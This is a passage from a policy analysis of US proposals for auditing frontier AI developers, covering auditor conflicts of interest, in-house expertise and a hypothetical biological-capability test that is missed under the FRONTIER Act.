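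Outside supervision does not eliminate the problem either. In 2018 American prosecutors charged former PCAOB staff and former partners at KPMG, an accounting firm, over leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the staff had moved to KPMG, and another had hoped to work there. A board for AI auditors would hire from a much smaller profession, so it would also need cooling-off rules for its own inspectors.

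### Keeping skill and responsibility inside the developer

ARI would require each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. If a contractor's test proved worthless, the regulator could ask that officer why the developer had accepted it. But an officer without authority over budgets or releases could become a scapegoat.

The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this because its compliance auditor must assess how the developer designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for the framework. But although the lead auditor must sign the audit and the IVO's lead partner must certify the assessment, no executive has to sign the developer's response. American securities law, by contrast, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports. A similar requirement would give executives at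 AI developers a personal reason to read the verifier's findings.

A duty to answer findings keeps some responsibility in-house because someone at the developer has to understand a criticism well enough to reply, although under the FRONTIER Act the developer could hire a consultant to draft the reply. ARI thinks developers should face a stronger consequence, a halt to further development or deployment until they and their examiners resolve any dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate. That would discourage developers from ignoring findings, but it would also let a mistaken examiner delay a safe product.

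None of the FRONTIER Act, AB 1405, ARI's blueprint, or Brundage and colleagues' proposal requires a developer to do any particular safety work with its own staff, and nobody else is known to have proposed such a requirement for AI. ARI does reserve a core set of tasks for the government, including judging whether frameworks are adequate, inspecting verifiers and settling disagreements between examiners. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers' internal teams carry out risk assessments with outsiders in a supporting role, but this describes current practice and is not a rule.

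Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the operator of a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer", with enough qualified staff of its own to understand the hazards, specify what contractors must do and judge whether they have done it well. A similar rule for AI could require a developer's own employees to rerun a sample of each contractor's tests, keep the complete records and be able to explain the methods to a regulator. The developer could still hire specialists for the rest.

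Such a rule would cost money and draw scarce experts away from independent evaluators. A developer could also formally comply by hiring two biologists and ignoring them. A regulator would learn more by asking those biologists to reproduce a result than by checking how many the developer employs.

### A missed hazard under the FRONTIER Act

In a hypothetical case, a very large developer hires a laboratory to test whether its new model could help someone make a pathogen. The laboratory asks several hundred written questions and finds little danger. But the model can also examine photographs of failed experiments and explain what went wrong, which would help a novice much more. Nobody tests this, and the developer releases the model on 1 March.

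| Step in the Act | Where the hazard would be caught | How it could pass |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's framework | The Under Secretary's rules require tests with every type of input the model accepts | The framework promises only to test for biological risks |
| The report on the new model | A reader notices that all the test questions were written | The report must list the model's types of output, but not its types of input |
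| The annual compliance audit | The framework promised tests with images, and nobody ran them | The developer did everything the framework promised |
| The IVO's assessment | The IVO compares the tests with the model's abilities and asks about images | The IVO's own methods also rely on written questions |
| An extra assessment | The Under Secretary hears of the danger and orders one | Nobody tells the Under Secretary |
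| An emergency order | The IVO refers the danger to the Secretary of Commerce, who judges it imminent | The IVO or the Secretary does not consider it imminent |

The IVO has the best chance of catching the mistake before anyone exploits it, because its task includes judging whether the tests were good enough. That chance would shrink if the IVO subcontracted its biological work to the laboratory that had run the original test. The bill applies the IVO's conflict-of-interest rules to subcontractors but leaves the Under Secretary to write those rules. California's ban on auditing one's own work would be a good model.

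On 10 June a university team publishes a demonstration of what the model can do with photographs. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident" does not apply, because the definition leaves out a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used to cause harm. The public's channel for reporting to the Under Secretary covers the same incidents. The developer must also send the Under Secretary regular summaries of catastrophic risks, but only those arising from its internal use of models.

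The IVO reads the university's work and determines on 17 June that its earlier approval no longer holds. It must report this to the government and the developer by 24 June. If it reports on the last day, the developer has until 1 July to reply, the IVO has until 8 July to give its opinion of the reply, and the developer must send both to the Under Secretary by 15 July. Customers could keep using the model throughout this period unless the developer withdrew the image feature itself or the Secretary issued an emergency order.

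Congress could shorten the delay by listing the discovery of a dangerous ability that earlier tests missed as a critical safety incident. The developer would then have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that the ability had been demonstrated, without waiting for its IVO to reach a conclusion. ARI would similarly require each framework to state when the developer will notify federal authorities, but the developer would write that passage itself, subject to the government's minimum standards.
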